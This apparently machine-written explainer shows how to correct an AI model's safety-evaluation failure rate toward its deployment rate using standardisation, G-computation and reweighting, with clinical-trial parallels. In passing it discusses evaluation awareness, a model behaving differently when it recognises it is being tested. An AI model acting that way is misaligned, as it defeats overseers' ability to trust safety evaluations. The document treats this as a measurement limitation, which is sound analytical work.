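# Predicting an AI model's failure rate in deployment by standardising safety evaluation results, and what happens where covariate overlap fails

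## Why does a failure rate measured on a test set differ from the rate in use?

Companies normally run safety evaluations before releasing a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They send the model a collection of prompts, and a grader (a person or another model) marks a response as a failure if it shows some unwanted behaviour, such as harassment or help with a crime. The prompts and their graded responses make up the evaluation set, and the failure rate in a company's safety documents is the share of those responses marked as failures.

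Most readers of a safety document want to know how often the model will fail on deployment traffic, meaning whatever real users send after release. The failure rate on the evaluation set does not measure this directly, because the set is not a random sample of that traffic. Clinical trials have the same problem, since their participants differ from the patients who later take the drug. Since the end of the 2000s, epidemiologists have developed methods to correct for the difference. These methods also work for language models, under conditions that are often hard to meet.

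### How developers choose the prompts

Researchers write some evaluation prompts by hand and generate others with language models. For its voice model GPT-Live, OpenAI generated text prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The prompts targeted policy boundaries and situations too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Developers also search real conversations and keep the difficult ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats these adversarially selected conversations as a strong baseline among traditional tests, because they at least come from real use.

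The disallowed-content tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, are of this last kind. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, because successive models passed almost everything in its older tests and their scores barely differed. A hard test also produces more failures per graded prompt, and developers need failures to see what to fix.

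*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 public benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only risks the designers had defined beforehand, 89% use a fixed set of data, and 68% consist of single-turn exchanges, although many users talk to a chatbot at length. 79% report a simple proportion of passes or failures. That proportion is an average over the chosen prompts, so a different choice would give a different average for the same model.

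### How large the gap can be

The GPT-5.5 card gives both a test-set result and an estimated rate in use for harassment. On the challenging harassment prompts, 82.2% of the model's responses were acceptable, a failure rate of 17.8%. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and estimated that about 0.056% of all conversation turns would look like harassment violations, roughly 1/320 of the test-set rate.

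Part of that ratio comes from the different denominators. The 17.8% is a share of prompts chosen for the harassment test, while the 0.056% is a share of turns on every subject, most of which have nothing to do with harassment. The lower figure is also an estimate from a procedure that OpenAI calls experimental and sometimes significantly biased, and excludes the effect of the filters that operate around the model. Still, it is much closer than the 17.8% to what a user would mean by "how often does this happen?" At 0.056%, a thousand randomly chosen turns would contain about half a failure on average, so a small random sample of traffic is a poor place to look for failures.

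OpenAI warns that error rates on the challenging prompts do not represent average production traffic. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for several other tests, including those that use jailbreak prompts written by attacker models to defeat earlier GPT models and those that use conversations users had flagged for factual errors.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes the mean failure rate over 90 test prompts, from 9,000 generated responses per model, and multiplies it by an expected number of queries to get an expected number of incidents. The many repetitions make the rate on those 90 prompts precise, but they don't make the 90 more representative of the prompts users send. The multiplication is correct only if users' prompts lead to failures as often, on average, as the test prompts do.

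Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public archive of chatbot conversations. Measured by the words in each prompt, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Measured by a neural network's representation of each sentence, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. The benchmarks therefore do not resemble ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to check this against.

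A model's failure rate can also be higher in use than on a test, so the test rate is not a safe upper limit. Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench. If the prompts are independent, that result puts its failure rate on prompts of the same kind below 0.57% with 95% confidence. It sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, as Kaur shows, because the model might fail only on some type of prompt that is almost absent from the test and makes up nearly all of the traffic. Milder versions of this do happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. A claim about deployment based on a test result needs an assumption that links the two, and the methods from medicine are largely a way of making that assumption explicit.

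### The parallel with clinical trials

In 1988 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published early results from the Physicians' Health Study, a randomised trial of aspirin in male American doctors. So few participants had died of cardiovascular disease that the investigators asked whether the benefit would hold for other men. Trial participants are often healthier, younger or easier to recruit than the people who later receive the treatment.

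An unusual sample gives a wrong answer only if the trait that makes it unusual also affects the result. Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, simulated an experiment on whether generative AI helps programmers find defects when they review code. Inexperienced programmers gained most from the AI and were also the most likely to take part. The true average benefit was 16.7 points on a performance scale, but over 50 runs a plain comparison of programmers with and without AI greatly overestimated it. Two methods that also used the distribution of experience in the wider population came much closer, though one method's estimates varied widely between runs. The plain comparison would have been fine if experience had made no difference to the benefit, or if the volunteers had been as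 experienced as everyone else.

Covariates are measured characteristics, which for a language model are features of a prompt, its context or its user. Covariate shift is a difference in the mix of these characteristics between the sample and the population. For evaluations in general, *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) matches the prompt to a patient's characteristics, the choice of model to the treatment, and the graded result to the medical outcome. The full correspondence for a safety evaluation is as follows.

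| In a clinical trial | In a safety evaluation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | Evaluation set | S = 1 |
| Patients who will receive the treatment | Deployment traffic | S = 0 |
| Age, severity of illness, other conditions | Topic, language, length, tool access | X |
| Treatment | The model under test | fixed |
| Outcome, such as a heart attack | Failure (1) or no failure (0) | Y |

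The parallel is imperfect because a trial's investigators usually want to carry over the difference between two treatments, while a developer who asks how often one model will fail wants to carry over a single rate. The covariates that matter to the developer are therefore those with which the failure rate itself varies, called failure modifiers here.

The aspirin trial's investigators did not distinguish between two ways of extending its result. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on these methods, notes that they asked about both male physicians who had not taken part and American men who are not physicians. The trial recruited from male physicians, so its sample lay inside that population, and extending the result to all male physicians is *generalising*. Men who are not physicians could not have entered the trial, and extending the result to them is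 *transporting*. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), guidance endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, accepts the distinction but treats it in practice as a continuum, since a study and its target population often overlap in part.

A developer who grades a random sample of October's conversations to estimate October's failure rate is generalising. A developer who uses handwritten or synthetic prompts to make claims about users is transporting, because those prompts were never part of the traffic. OpenAI's challenging prompts fall in between, because they come from real conversations with older models but are used to predict failures on what people will send to a new one. Most safety evaluations are therefore closer to transporting. The calculations are much the same in both cases, as Webster-Clark and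 colleagues point out. The difference is that random sampling gives every kind of prompt in the traffic some chance of selection, which can't be taken for granted when somebody composes the set.

### Notation and the two conditions

Write $X$ for a prompt's covariates, and let $Y=1$ if the grader marks the response as a failure and $Y=0$ if not. $S=1$ marks a prompt in the evaluation set and $S=0$ a prompt in the traffic. The developer knows $X$ and $Y$ for every evaluation prompt, but only $X$ for the traffic. The evaluation gives $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$, the failure rate among evaluation prompts. The wanted quantity is $P(Y=1 \mid S=0)$, the failure rate in the target population, which here is the traffic as a whole. (It could equally be the prompts from one country, or conversations or users instead of single prompts.)

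$Y$ records a grader's verdict, which can be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate content, down from its predecessor's 0.943, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The methods below do not fix such errors. A corrected rate is how often the same grader, using the same definition of failure, would mark responses in deployment traffic as failures.

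Two conditions link the evaluation to the traffic.

*Conditional exchangeability* means that the model fails equally often in evaluation and in deployment on prompts with the same covariates, so $P(Y=1 \mid X=x, S=1) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x, S=0)$.

*Overlap*, or positivity, means that every kind of prompt found in the traffic could also appear in the evaluation set. In symbols, $P(S=1 \mid X=x) > 0$ for every $x$ with $P(X=x \mid S=0) > 0$.

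Overlap requires the evaluation set to include every kind of prompt that users send, because a kind it leaves out has no measured failure rate to carry over to deployment. The set can also contain prompts that no user would ever send. Grading these wastes some effort but doesn't bias the predicted failure rate.

Conditional exchangeability is easier to assume by accident. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each harm category by the frequency of that category in real conversations. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate and toxicity prompts. Those categories make up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries in WildChat, another archive of real chatbot use, so the method estimates about 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries. These estimates are a clear improvement on the raw scores, but they are right only if a self-harm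 query in WildChat leads to a failure as often as a self-harm prompt in the benchmark, and a shared topic is weak evidence that it does.

OpenAI chose its challenging prompts because earlier models handled them badly. A harassment conversation from that set is probably harder than one of the same length and language from real traffic, so correcting for topic, length and language would still leave the estimated failure rate too high. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI lists this among the limits on its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. The model could then fail at different rates in testing and in use, even on identical prompts.

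### A worked example

Suppose a developer has graded a model's responses to 1,000 prompts and recorded one covariate, the kind of prompt. Ordinary prompts are everyday requests, sensitive prompts touch on subjects such as medicine or weapons without any sign of bad intent, and adversarial prompts are written to make the model misbehave. The developer has also sorted a large sample of its traffic into these three kinds, but has not graded the responses in that sample.

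| Kind of prompt | Graded prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of evaluation set | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 20% | 95% |
| Sensitive | 300 | 6 | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 500 | 50 | 10% | 50% | 0.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | 100% | 100% |

The crude rate, the one a benchmark would report, is 57 failures in 1,000 prompts, or 5.7%. It is also an average of the three group rates, with the evaluation set's own shares as weights:

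$$0.20 \times 0.5\% + 0.30 \times 2\% + 0.50 \times 10\% = 5.7\%.$$

Adversarial prompts account for 50 of the 57 failures, and they are 250 times as common in the evaluation set as in the traffic. Applying the crude rate to a million user prompts gives a forecast of 57,000 failures, which assumes that half the prompts are adversarial, as in the evaluation set.

The 5.7% depends on the developer's mix of prompts as much as on the model. If the evaluation set had contained 800 ordinary, 100 sensitive and 100 adversarial prompts, and each group's failure rate had stayed the same, the model would have produced 16 failures, a crude rate of 1.6%. G-computation removes this dependence by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of traffic instead of its share of the evaluation set.

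Crude failure rates can also mislead when comparing models. A second model might fail on 2 of the 200 ordinary prompts, 6 of the 300 sensitive ones and 40 of the 500 adversarial ones. Its crude rate is 4.8%, so it looks safer than the first model on the test. But on ordinary prompts, which make up 95% of the traffic, its measured failure rate is twice as high, although this reflects only two failures compared with one.

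## How does G-computation turn test results into a deployment rate?

G-computation estimates the deployment failure rate in two stages. The developer first uses the graded prompts to estimate how often the model fails on each kind of prompt, then averages those rates over the prompts that users send. With only a few kinds of prompt, this is ordinary standardisation and takes one line of arithmetic. With many covariates, the developer has to estimate the rates with a statistical model, and most of the difficulty is in fitting it.

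### The calculation for three kinds of prompt

In the worked example, weighting the failure rates on ordinary, sensitive and adversarial prompts by their shares of the traffic gives a standardised rate of

$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.048 \times 2\% + 0.002 \times 10\% = 0.475\% + 0.096\% + 0.020\% = 0.591\%.$$

This is about a tenth of the crude rate of 5.7%, and the forecast for a million user prompts falls from 57,000 failures to about 5,900. Standardising also reverses the ranking of the two models. The second has the lower crude rate, but its standardised rate is $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.048 \times 2\% + 0.002 \times 8\% = 1.06\%$, nearly twice that of the first.

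Neither figure is very reliable yet. Ordinary prompts account for 0.475 of the first model's 0.591 percentage points, or 80%, and that part rests on one observed failure. Without that failure the estimate would have been 0.12%, and with a second it would have been 1.07%. Adversarial prompts produced most of the observed failures, 50 in all, but contribute only 3% of the estimate. A failure on an ordinary prompt counts for about 1,200 times as much as one on an adversarial prompt, because 200 graded ordinary prompts represent 95% of the traffic while 500 adversarial ones represent 0.2%. An evaluation set built to find many failures is therefore poorly suited to estimating the deployment rate, even after standardisation.

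### The formula and its derivation

The epidemiologist James Robins published the G-formula in 1986, in work on how long-lasting exposures affect workers' mortality. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020), a review, credits Robins with the method of fitting a model to trial participants' outcomes and then averaging its predictions over the covariates of a target population. For a single language model the formula is

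$$\psi = E\big[\,E(Y \mid X, S=1)\,\big|\,S=0\,\big].$$

The inner expectation of the formula is the failure rate among evaluation prompts with covariates $X$, written $m(X)$. The outer expectation averages $m(X)$ over the covariates found in deployment traffic. The formula uses no graded responses from deployment.

The derivation starts from the quantity the developer wants. Because $Y$ is either 0 or 1, its average is the failure rate:

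$$P(Y=1 \mid S=0) = E[Y \mid S=0].$$

An overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by the size of each group. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations, and it holds without any assumption about the evaluation:

$$E[Y \mid S=0] = E\big[\,E(Y \mid X, S=0)\,\big|\,S=0\,\big].$$

The inner term is now the failure rate among traffic prompts with covariates $X$, which nobody has measured. Conditional exchangeability makes it equal to the failure rate among evaluation prompts with the same covariates, which the developer has measured:

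$$E\big[\,E(Y \mid X, S=0)\,\big|\,S=0\,\big] = E\big[\,E(Y \mid X, S=1)\,\big|\,S=0\,\big] = \psi.$$

This substitution also needs overlap, because without it $E(Y \mid X=x, S=1)$ is undefined for some prompts in the traffic. When $X$ takes a limited number of values, the result is the weighted sum used above,

$$\psi = \sum_x m(x)\,P(X=x \mid S=0).$$

For a continuous covariate such as prompt length, the sum becomes an integral over the covariate's distribution in the target population. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) uses this integral form.

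The symbol $Y$ also hides an assumption. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial on the medical version, calls it consistency. It requires that taking part in the trial affects a patient's outcome only through the treatment, which rules out Hawthorne effects, where people behave differently because they know that someone is studying them. Evaluation awareness would be the equivalent in a language model. The developer must also test the system it will release, with the same sampling settings and the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model).

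### Failure modifiers

Subtracting the standardised rate from the crude one shows when the correction matters:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - \psi = \sum_x m(x)\,\big[P(X=x \mid S=1) - P(X=x \mid S=0)\big].$$

The sum is zero if $m(x)$ is constant or if the evaluation set and the traffic contain the same mix of prompts. The correction therefore changes the answer only when prompt features that affect the failure rate are distributed differently in the two. For the developer's three kinds of prompt, the sum is $-0.375 + 0.504 + 4.980 = 5.109$ percentage points, nearly all of it from the surplus of adversarial prompts.

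The term "prediction error modifier" comes from *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021), which defines it relative to a particular model and measure of performance. Failure modifiers are also specific to a model and a measure. The language of a prompt might strongly affect one model's failure rate but barely affect its successor's, or it might affect the rate of factual errors but not the rate of harassment. A list of failure modifiers drawn up for last year's model is therefore at most a starting point for a new one.

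In medicine, G-computation has produced both small and large corrections. Dahabreh and colleagues used data on 1,686 heart patients, including 731 who had joined a randomised trial of surgery and 955 who had declined. The ten-year risk of death after surgery was 17.4% in the trial and an estimated 18.9%, by G-computation, for the patients who had declined. For drug treatment alone, the figures were 20.4% and 20.1%. The corrections were small because the two groups were similar to begin with.

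Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Inferences from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations*, reviewed 15 papers of this kind, one of which allowed a check against real outcomes. In a trial of schizophrenia treatments, patients who stayed on oral drugs averaged 0.43 psychiatric hospital admissions over 18 months, while comparable patients in Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, averaged 0.83. After the researchers adjusted the trial group to resemble the Medicaid patients, its average was 0.80. A developer wants much the same kind of prediction, a single rate carried over from testing to ordinary use. But the standard error rose from 0.14 to 0.37, so the close match was partly luck.

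### Measures other than the failure rate

Researchers first used these formulas to carry treatment effects over from one population to another. Steingrimsson and colleagues showed that the same argument works for the performance of a prediction model, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of disease. They replaced the outcome with a loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction was, and averaged the expected loss over the target population's covariates. In their simulation, a correctly specified model had a mean squared error of about 22.5 in the population that supplied the data and 45.8 in the target population. The relationship between covariates and outcomes was the same in both populations, but the target population contained more cases that were hard to predict.

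Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, applied G-computation to a loss and called the result the conditional loss estimator. It fits a model of the expected loss given the covariates, predicts the loss for each member of the target sample, and averages the predictions. They used it on a model for diagnosing lung cancer, with outcomes from 25,825 people in the CT-scan arm of a screening trial and covariates from 189 people in a national health survey, which had not followed anyone up for cancer. The estimated Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.049 for the national population, substantially worse than the estimate from the trial data alone.

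In a safety evaluation the failure itself can serve as the loss, and the condition needed is then as weak as it can be. A plain failure rate is an average, so the evaluation and the traffic need only have equal average outcomes at each value of $X$. For an outcome that is 0 or 1, the average also fixes the whole distribution, as Steingrimsson and colleagues point out: if 2% of outcomes are 1, the other 98% must be 0. Morrison and colleagues use the same fact to simplify the Brier score. If $g$ is the predicted probability, then because $Y^2 = Y$,

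$$E[(Y-g)^2 \mid X] = m(X)(1-2g) + g^2,$$

and a model of the failure probability is all that the calculation requires.

That shortcut fails when the grader gives a severity score instead of a verdict. Suppose that on some kind of prompt every evaluation response scores 2 out of 10, while in deployment 80% of responses score 0 and 20% score 10. The average severity is 2 in both places, so standardising the average gives the right answer. But the share of responses scoring 8 or more is zero in the evaluation and 20% in deployment. Carrying over that share, or a mean squared severity, requires the evaluation and deployment to have the same distribution of scores at each value of $X$, not just the same average.

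### The algorithm step by step

With more than a handful of covariates, the developer can no longer read $m(x)$ off a table and has to estimate it. The estimator in Dahabreh and colleagues' tutorial, written for a single model, is

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,S_i=0} \hat m(X_i),$$

where $n_0$ is the number of prompts sampled from the traffic and $\hat m$ is the fitted outcome model. The procedure is as follows.

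1. Fix the failure and the target. The developer writes down what the grader will count as a failure and which prompts the rate should describe, including the product, the period and the countries. "Harassment in all prompts sent to the chat app in October" is a usable target. "Harassment in real use" is too vague to sample from.

2. Choose the covariates. Each graded prompt and each traffic prompt needs a value for every covariate, measured in the same way. If people label the topics in the evaluation set and a classifier labels them in the traffic, a disagreement between the two will look like a difference in the mix of topics. The covariates have to describe the prompt, its context or the user, and not the response, because the new model has not yet answered the traffic prompts.

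3. Fit the outcome model on the graded prompts. Logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of the covariates, is the usual choice. A complication arises if graders have looked at only some responses, for example those that an automatic filter flagged. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed an estimator that corrects for this selection and for covariate shift together, provided the selection depended on recorded features. On intensive-care records it tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two.

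4. Predict a failure probability for each ungraded traffic prompt. It is important to keep the probabilities as they are. Turning them into yes-or-no verdicts at a threshold of 50% would probably give an estimated failure rate of zero, since hardly any single prompt is more likely than not to cause a failure.

5. Average the predictions. The developer does not need to know what fraction of the traffic the sample represents, only that the sample is random. If it over-represents some users on purpose, each prediction needs a weight to undo that, as Morrison and colleagues did with the sampling weights of the health survey.

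6. Bootstrap both samples. The developer draws a new set of graded prompts from the original one, with replacement, does the same for the traffic prompts, and repeats steps 3 to 5. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates gives an interval. Both samples need redrawing because the graded prompts determine $\hat m$ and the traffic prompts determine the mix. Where many prompts come from one template or one user, the developer should redraw whole templates or users.

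About 37% of the bootstrap repetitions on the 1,000 graded prompts would leave out the single ordinary failure, and the estimate in those repetitions would drop to around 0.12%.

When the outcome model has the right form, few methods give more precise estimates than G-computation. In Dahabreh and colleagues' simulations, it had the lowest variance of all the methods that corrected for the difference in populations. With 200 trial participants in a cohort of 2,000, its variance was 0.08, compared with 1.13 for the better of two weighting estimators.

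*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes G-computation within a single randomised trial, where predictions are averaged over the trial's own participants. In that setting, the common regression models give a consistent answer even if their form is wrong. This is no longer guaranteed when the predictions are averaged over a different population, and a wrong form is hard to notice. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood (the standard method, which chooses the coefficients that make the data most probable) always reproduces the overall failure rate of the data it was fitted to. Its average prediction on the 1,000 evaluation prompts will therefore be 5.7% even if its predictions for the ordinary ones are badly wrong. Even a regression with no covariates would match that rate, and its "corrected" deployment rate would also be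 5.7%.

A more useful check is to compare predicted and observed failures separately within the kinds of prompt that make up most of the traffic. The regression will also extrapolate to prompts unlike any in the evaluation set, without warning. Doubly robust estimators, which add a participation model, depend less on the outcome model being correct.

### Outcome models when failures are scarce

The simplest outcome model is a table of observed rates, like the one with three rows, but adding covariates soon leaves too few prompts in each row to estimate a rate reliably. Ten topics, five languages and four lengths make 200 combinations, which leaves five graded prompts for each, and most combinations will show no failures. An ordinary logistic regression estimates fewer parameters, but if some group has no failures, maximum likelihood drives its predicted rate to zero, even though 20 passing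 prompts don't show that failures in that group are impossible.

A common remedy is Firth's penalty, which keeps the estimates finite. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in a two-by-two table, the penalty has the same effect as adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. The penalty improves the coefficients but pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50%. In the paper's example, with 6 events among 105 people, the average prediction rises from 5.71% to 6.38%. The worst overestimate in the paper's simulations was 19.4%.

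Standardisation can make this bias much worse. The table applies the penalty to the developer's three kinds of prompt.

| | Observed rate | With Firth's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50% | 0.75% |
| Sensitive | 2.00% | 2.16% |
| Adversarial | 10.00% | 10.08% |
| Average over the evaluation set | 5.70% | 5.84% |
| Average over the traffic | 0.59% | 0.83% |

The extra half-failure has its largest effect on the ordinary prompts, so it raises the estimated deployment rate by 41% while hardly changing the average over the evaluation set. Puhr and colleagues propose lowering all the predictions by the same amount on the log-odds scale until their average matches the observed rate. This works well for predictions in the population that supplied the data, but here it would restore the evaluation average to 5.70% and leave the estimated deployment rate at about 0.81%.

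They also tested ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient towards zero. It had the smallest prediction errors in all but one of their scenarios, but it strongly overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. Traffic consists mostly of prompts with small failure probabilities, so a method with the smallest prediction errors overall could still overstate the deployment rate.

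Survey researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, since a national poll may include only a few people of a given age, education and state. They address it with multilevel regression and poststratification. *Know your population and know your model* (Kennedy and Gelman, 2019) describes a version with four steps. The researcher lists every combination of characteristics with its count in the population, fits a multilevel model to the survey answers, predicts the answer for each combination, and averages the predictions weighted by the counts, which survey researchers call poststratification. This procedure is G-computation with a multilevel outcome model.

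A multilevel model treats the groups' rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates from the data how widely they vary. The less they vary, the further each group's estimate moves from its own observed rate towards the common average. This is called partial pooling.

Suppose the 200 ordinary prompts cover 20 topics with ten prompts each, and the one failure was about travel. The raw failure rates are 10% for travel and zero for every other topic. If travel makes up 20% of ordinary traffic, the estimated rate on ordinary prompts is 2%. If it makes up 1%, the estimate is 0.1%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which topic the single failure fell in. Now suppose the fitted model pools across topics, with the same effect as adding 200 prompts with one failure to each topic. The estimate for travel becomes 2 in 210, or 0.95%, and for every other topic 1 in 210, or 0.48%. The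 estimated rate on ordinary prompts is then 0.57% if travel makes up 20% of the traffic and 0.48% if it makes up 1%.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI systems whose performance varies by domain. In the standard model they build on, the weight on a group's own estimate is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i},$$

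where $d_i$ is the sampling variance of that estimate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true rates around what the model's group-level covariates predict. The remaining weight, $1-\gamma_i$, goes to the prediction. One failure in 200 prompts gives a rate of 0.5% with a standard error of about 0.5 points. If true rates typically stray from their predictions by 0.5 points as well, the group's own data get half the weight.

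The estimates depend heavily on what rate the groups are pulled towards. If the regression omits the kind of prompt and pools ordinary prompts towards the crude 5.7%, even with a weight of only 50 prompts, their estimated rate becomes $(1 + 2.85)/250 = 1.54\%$, three times the observed rate. The regression therefore needs the kind of prompt as a predictor, so that ordinary topics pool with each other and not with jailbreaks. One of Kawano and colleagues' estimators does something like this by nesting domains within broader categories. In tests on a benchmark and on human-graded traffic from a deployed agent, where every true outcome was known, their pooled estimates were more accurate than estimates from each domain's own grades.

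Pooling reduces noise but does not correct biased selection within a group. Kawano and colleagues assume that each unit has a known chance of selection. To show what happens when this assumption fails, they sampled from a set of conversations that users had rated for satisfaction, with rejected responses about twice as likely to appear as the others. As the samples grew, the bias did not shrink, and the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A developer who fills an evaluation set with prompts that earlier models failed is selecting in much the same way.

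In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) estimated chatbot quality from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They sorted conversations into topics, estimated each topic's quality with partial pooling, and averaged the estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. But within every topic, unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating, so conditional exchangeability fails. In simulations with a public dataset, the models without outside information missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points when the researchers supplied rough figures for how often users click and how much more often they click thumbs-down, which pooling could not have recovered from the ratings alone.

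Kennedy and Gelman also doubt that their method would help much with a sample of only 50 people, because the estimates for new groups would be very noisy or depend strongly on the prior assumptions. Safety evaluations often have thousands of prompts, but the limiting factor is the number of failures on the prompts that users commonly send. With only one such failure, the choice of outcome model can matter as much as the data, as the gap between 0.59% and 0.83% shows.

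### Failures per prompt and failures per user

The averaging step also decides whose failure rate the developer reports. Take 1,000 users, of whom 900 send one prompt a day and 100 send 21. The model fails on 0.2% of the light users' prompts and 1% of the heavy users' prompts, perhaps because heavy users set it harder tasks. Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is

$$\frac{900 \times 0.2\% + 2{,}100 \times 1\%}{3{,}000} = 0.76\%.$$

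Averaged over users, with each person counting equally, it is

$$0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 0.28\%.$$

Heavy users are 10% of users but send 70% of the prompts, so they dominate the first figure but not the second. A third quantity is the share of users who meet at least one failure in a day. If failures are independent, a heavy user has a $1 - 0.99^{21} = 19\%$ chance of meeting one, and the share over all users is $0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 19\% = 2.1\%$.

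All three figures come from the same two failure rates, and which one to use depends on the question. A company estimating how many reports its moderators will handle needs the rate per prompt. Someone who wants to know how many people will encounter a failure needs the 2.1%, which is more than seven times the average over users.

Medical statisticians know this issue from trials that randomise whole hospitals or clinics. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* distinguishes an average over participants from an average over clusters, in which a small hospital counts as much as a large one. For a difference in means or proportions, the two averages differ if the treatment's effect varies with cluster size. In *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) warn that an estimator for one average may be biased for the other. Here the clusters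 are users, and the 0.76% and the 0.28% differ because the users who send the most prompts also see the highest failure rate.

Published figures can differ by a similar factor depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). These figures measure how common such conversations are, not how often the model fails, but confusing users with messages would still cause a sevenfold error.

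To get the average over users, the developer simply averages the predictions within each user and then across users. The share of users who meet at least one failure is harder to estimate because it depends on how failures cluster. If a heavy user's 21 prompts are all variations on one request, they might all fail or all pass, and the share would then be 0.28% instead of 2.1%. The outcome model gives the same predictions in both cases, so the developer has to grade several prompts from the same user, or whole conversations, to see whether failures cluster.

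## How does reweighting reach the same rate, and why combine the two?

G-computation estimates how often a language model fails on each kind of prompt, while reweighting estimates how the mix of prompts differs between the traffic and the evaluation set. Reweighting gives each graded response a weight equal to how common its kind of prompt is in the traffic relative to the evaluation set. The estimated failure rate is the weighted share of graded responses that are failures.

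The weights depend only on covariates, so a developer can calculate them before grading any responses. The same weights work for every type of failure and every AI model tested on the set, whereas G-computation needs a new outcome model each time.

### Weights from a density ratio

The derivation starts from the sum used in G-computation and multiplies and divides each term by $P(X=x \mid S=1)$:

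$$\psi = \sum_x m(x)\,P(X=x \mid S=0) = \sum_x m(x)\,w(x)\,P(X=x \mid S=1), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(X=x \mid S=0)}{P(X=x \mid S=1)}.$$

The last sum is an average over the evaluation set, so $\psi = E[w(X)\,Y \mid S=1]$. The weight $w(x)$ is the density ratio, the share of traffic with covariates $x$ divided by the share of the evaluation set with those covariates. Overlap guarantees that the denominator is not zero for any kind of prompt that users send.

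In the worked example, the weights come straight from the table of shares.

| Kind of prompt | Traffic share ÷ evaluation share | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% ÷ 20% | 4.75 | 1 | 4.75 |
| Sensitive | 4.8% ÷ 30% | 0.16 | 6 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial | 0.2% ÷ 50% | 0.004 | 50 | 0.20 |
| All | | | 57 | 5.91 |

The weights of the 1,000 prompts add up to 1,000, so the estimated deployment rate is 5.91 in 1,000, or 0.59%, as before.

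Unequal weights cost precision. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would carry about as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{200 \times 4.75^2 + 300 \times 0.16^2 + 500 \times 0.004^2} \approx 221.$$

This formula treats every response as equally unpredictable, which is only roughly true. Calculating the standard error directly from the three failure rates gives 0.48 percentage points, the same as for about 260 prompts drawn at random from the traffic. By either figure, about three quarters of the grading did not improve the estimate of the deployment rate.

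### Why a classifier can supply the weights

With many covariates, the developer can't read the shares off a table, and estimating two high-dimensional distributions in order to divide one by the other is hard. Bayes' rule offers an easier route:

$$\frac{P(X=x \mid S=0)}{P(X=x \mid S=1)} = \frac{P(S=0 \mid X=x)}{P(S=1 \mid X=x)} \times \frac{P(S=1)}{P(S=0)}.$$

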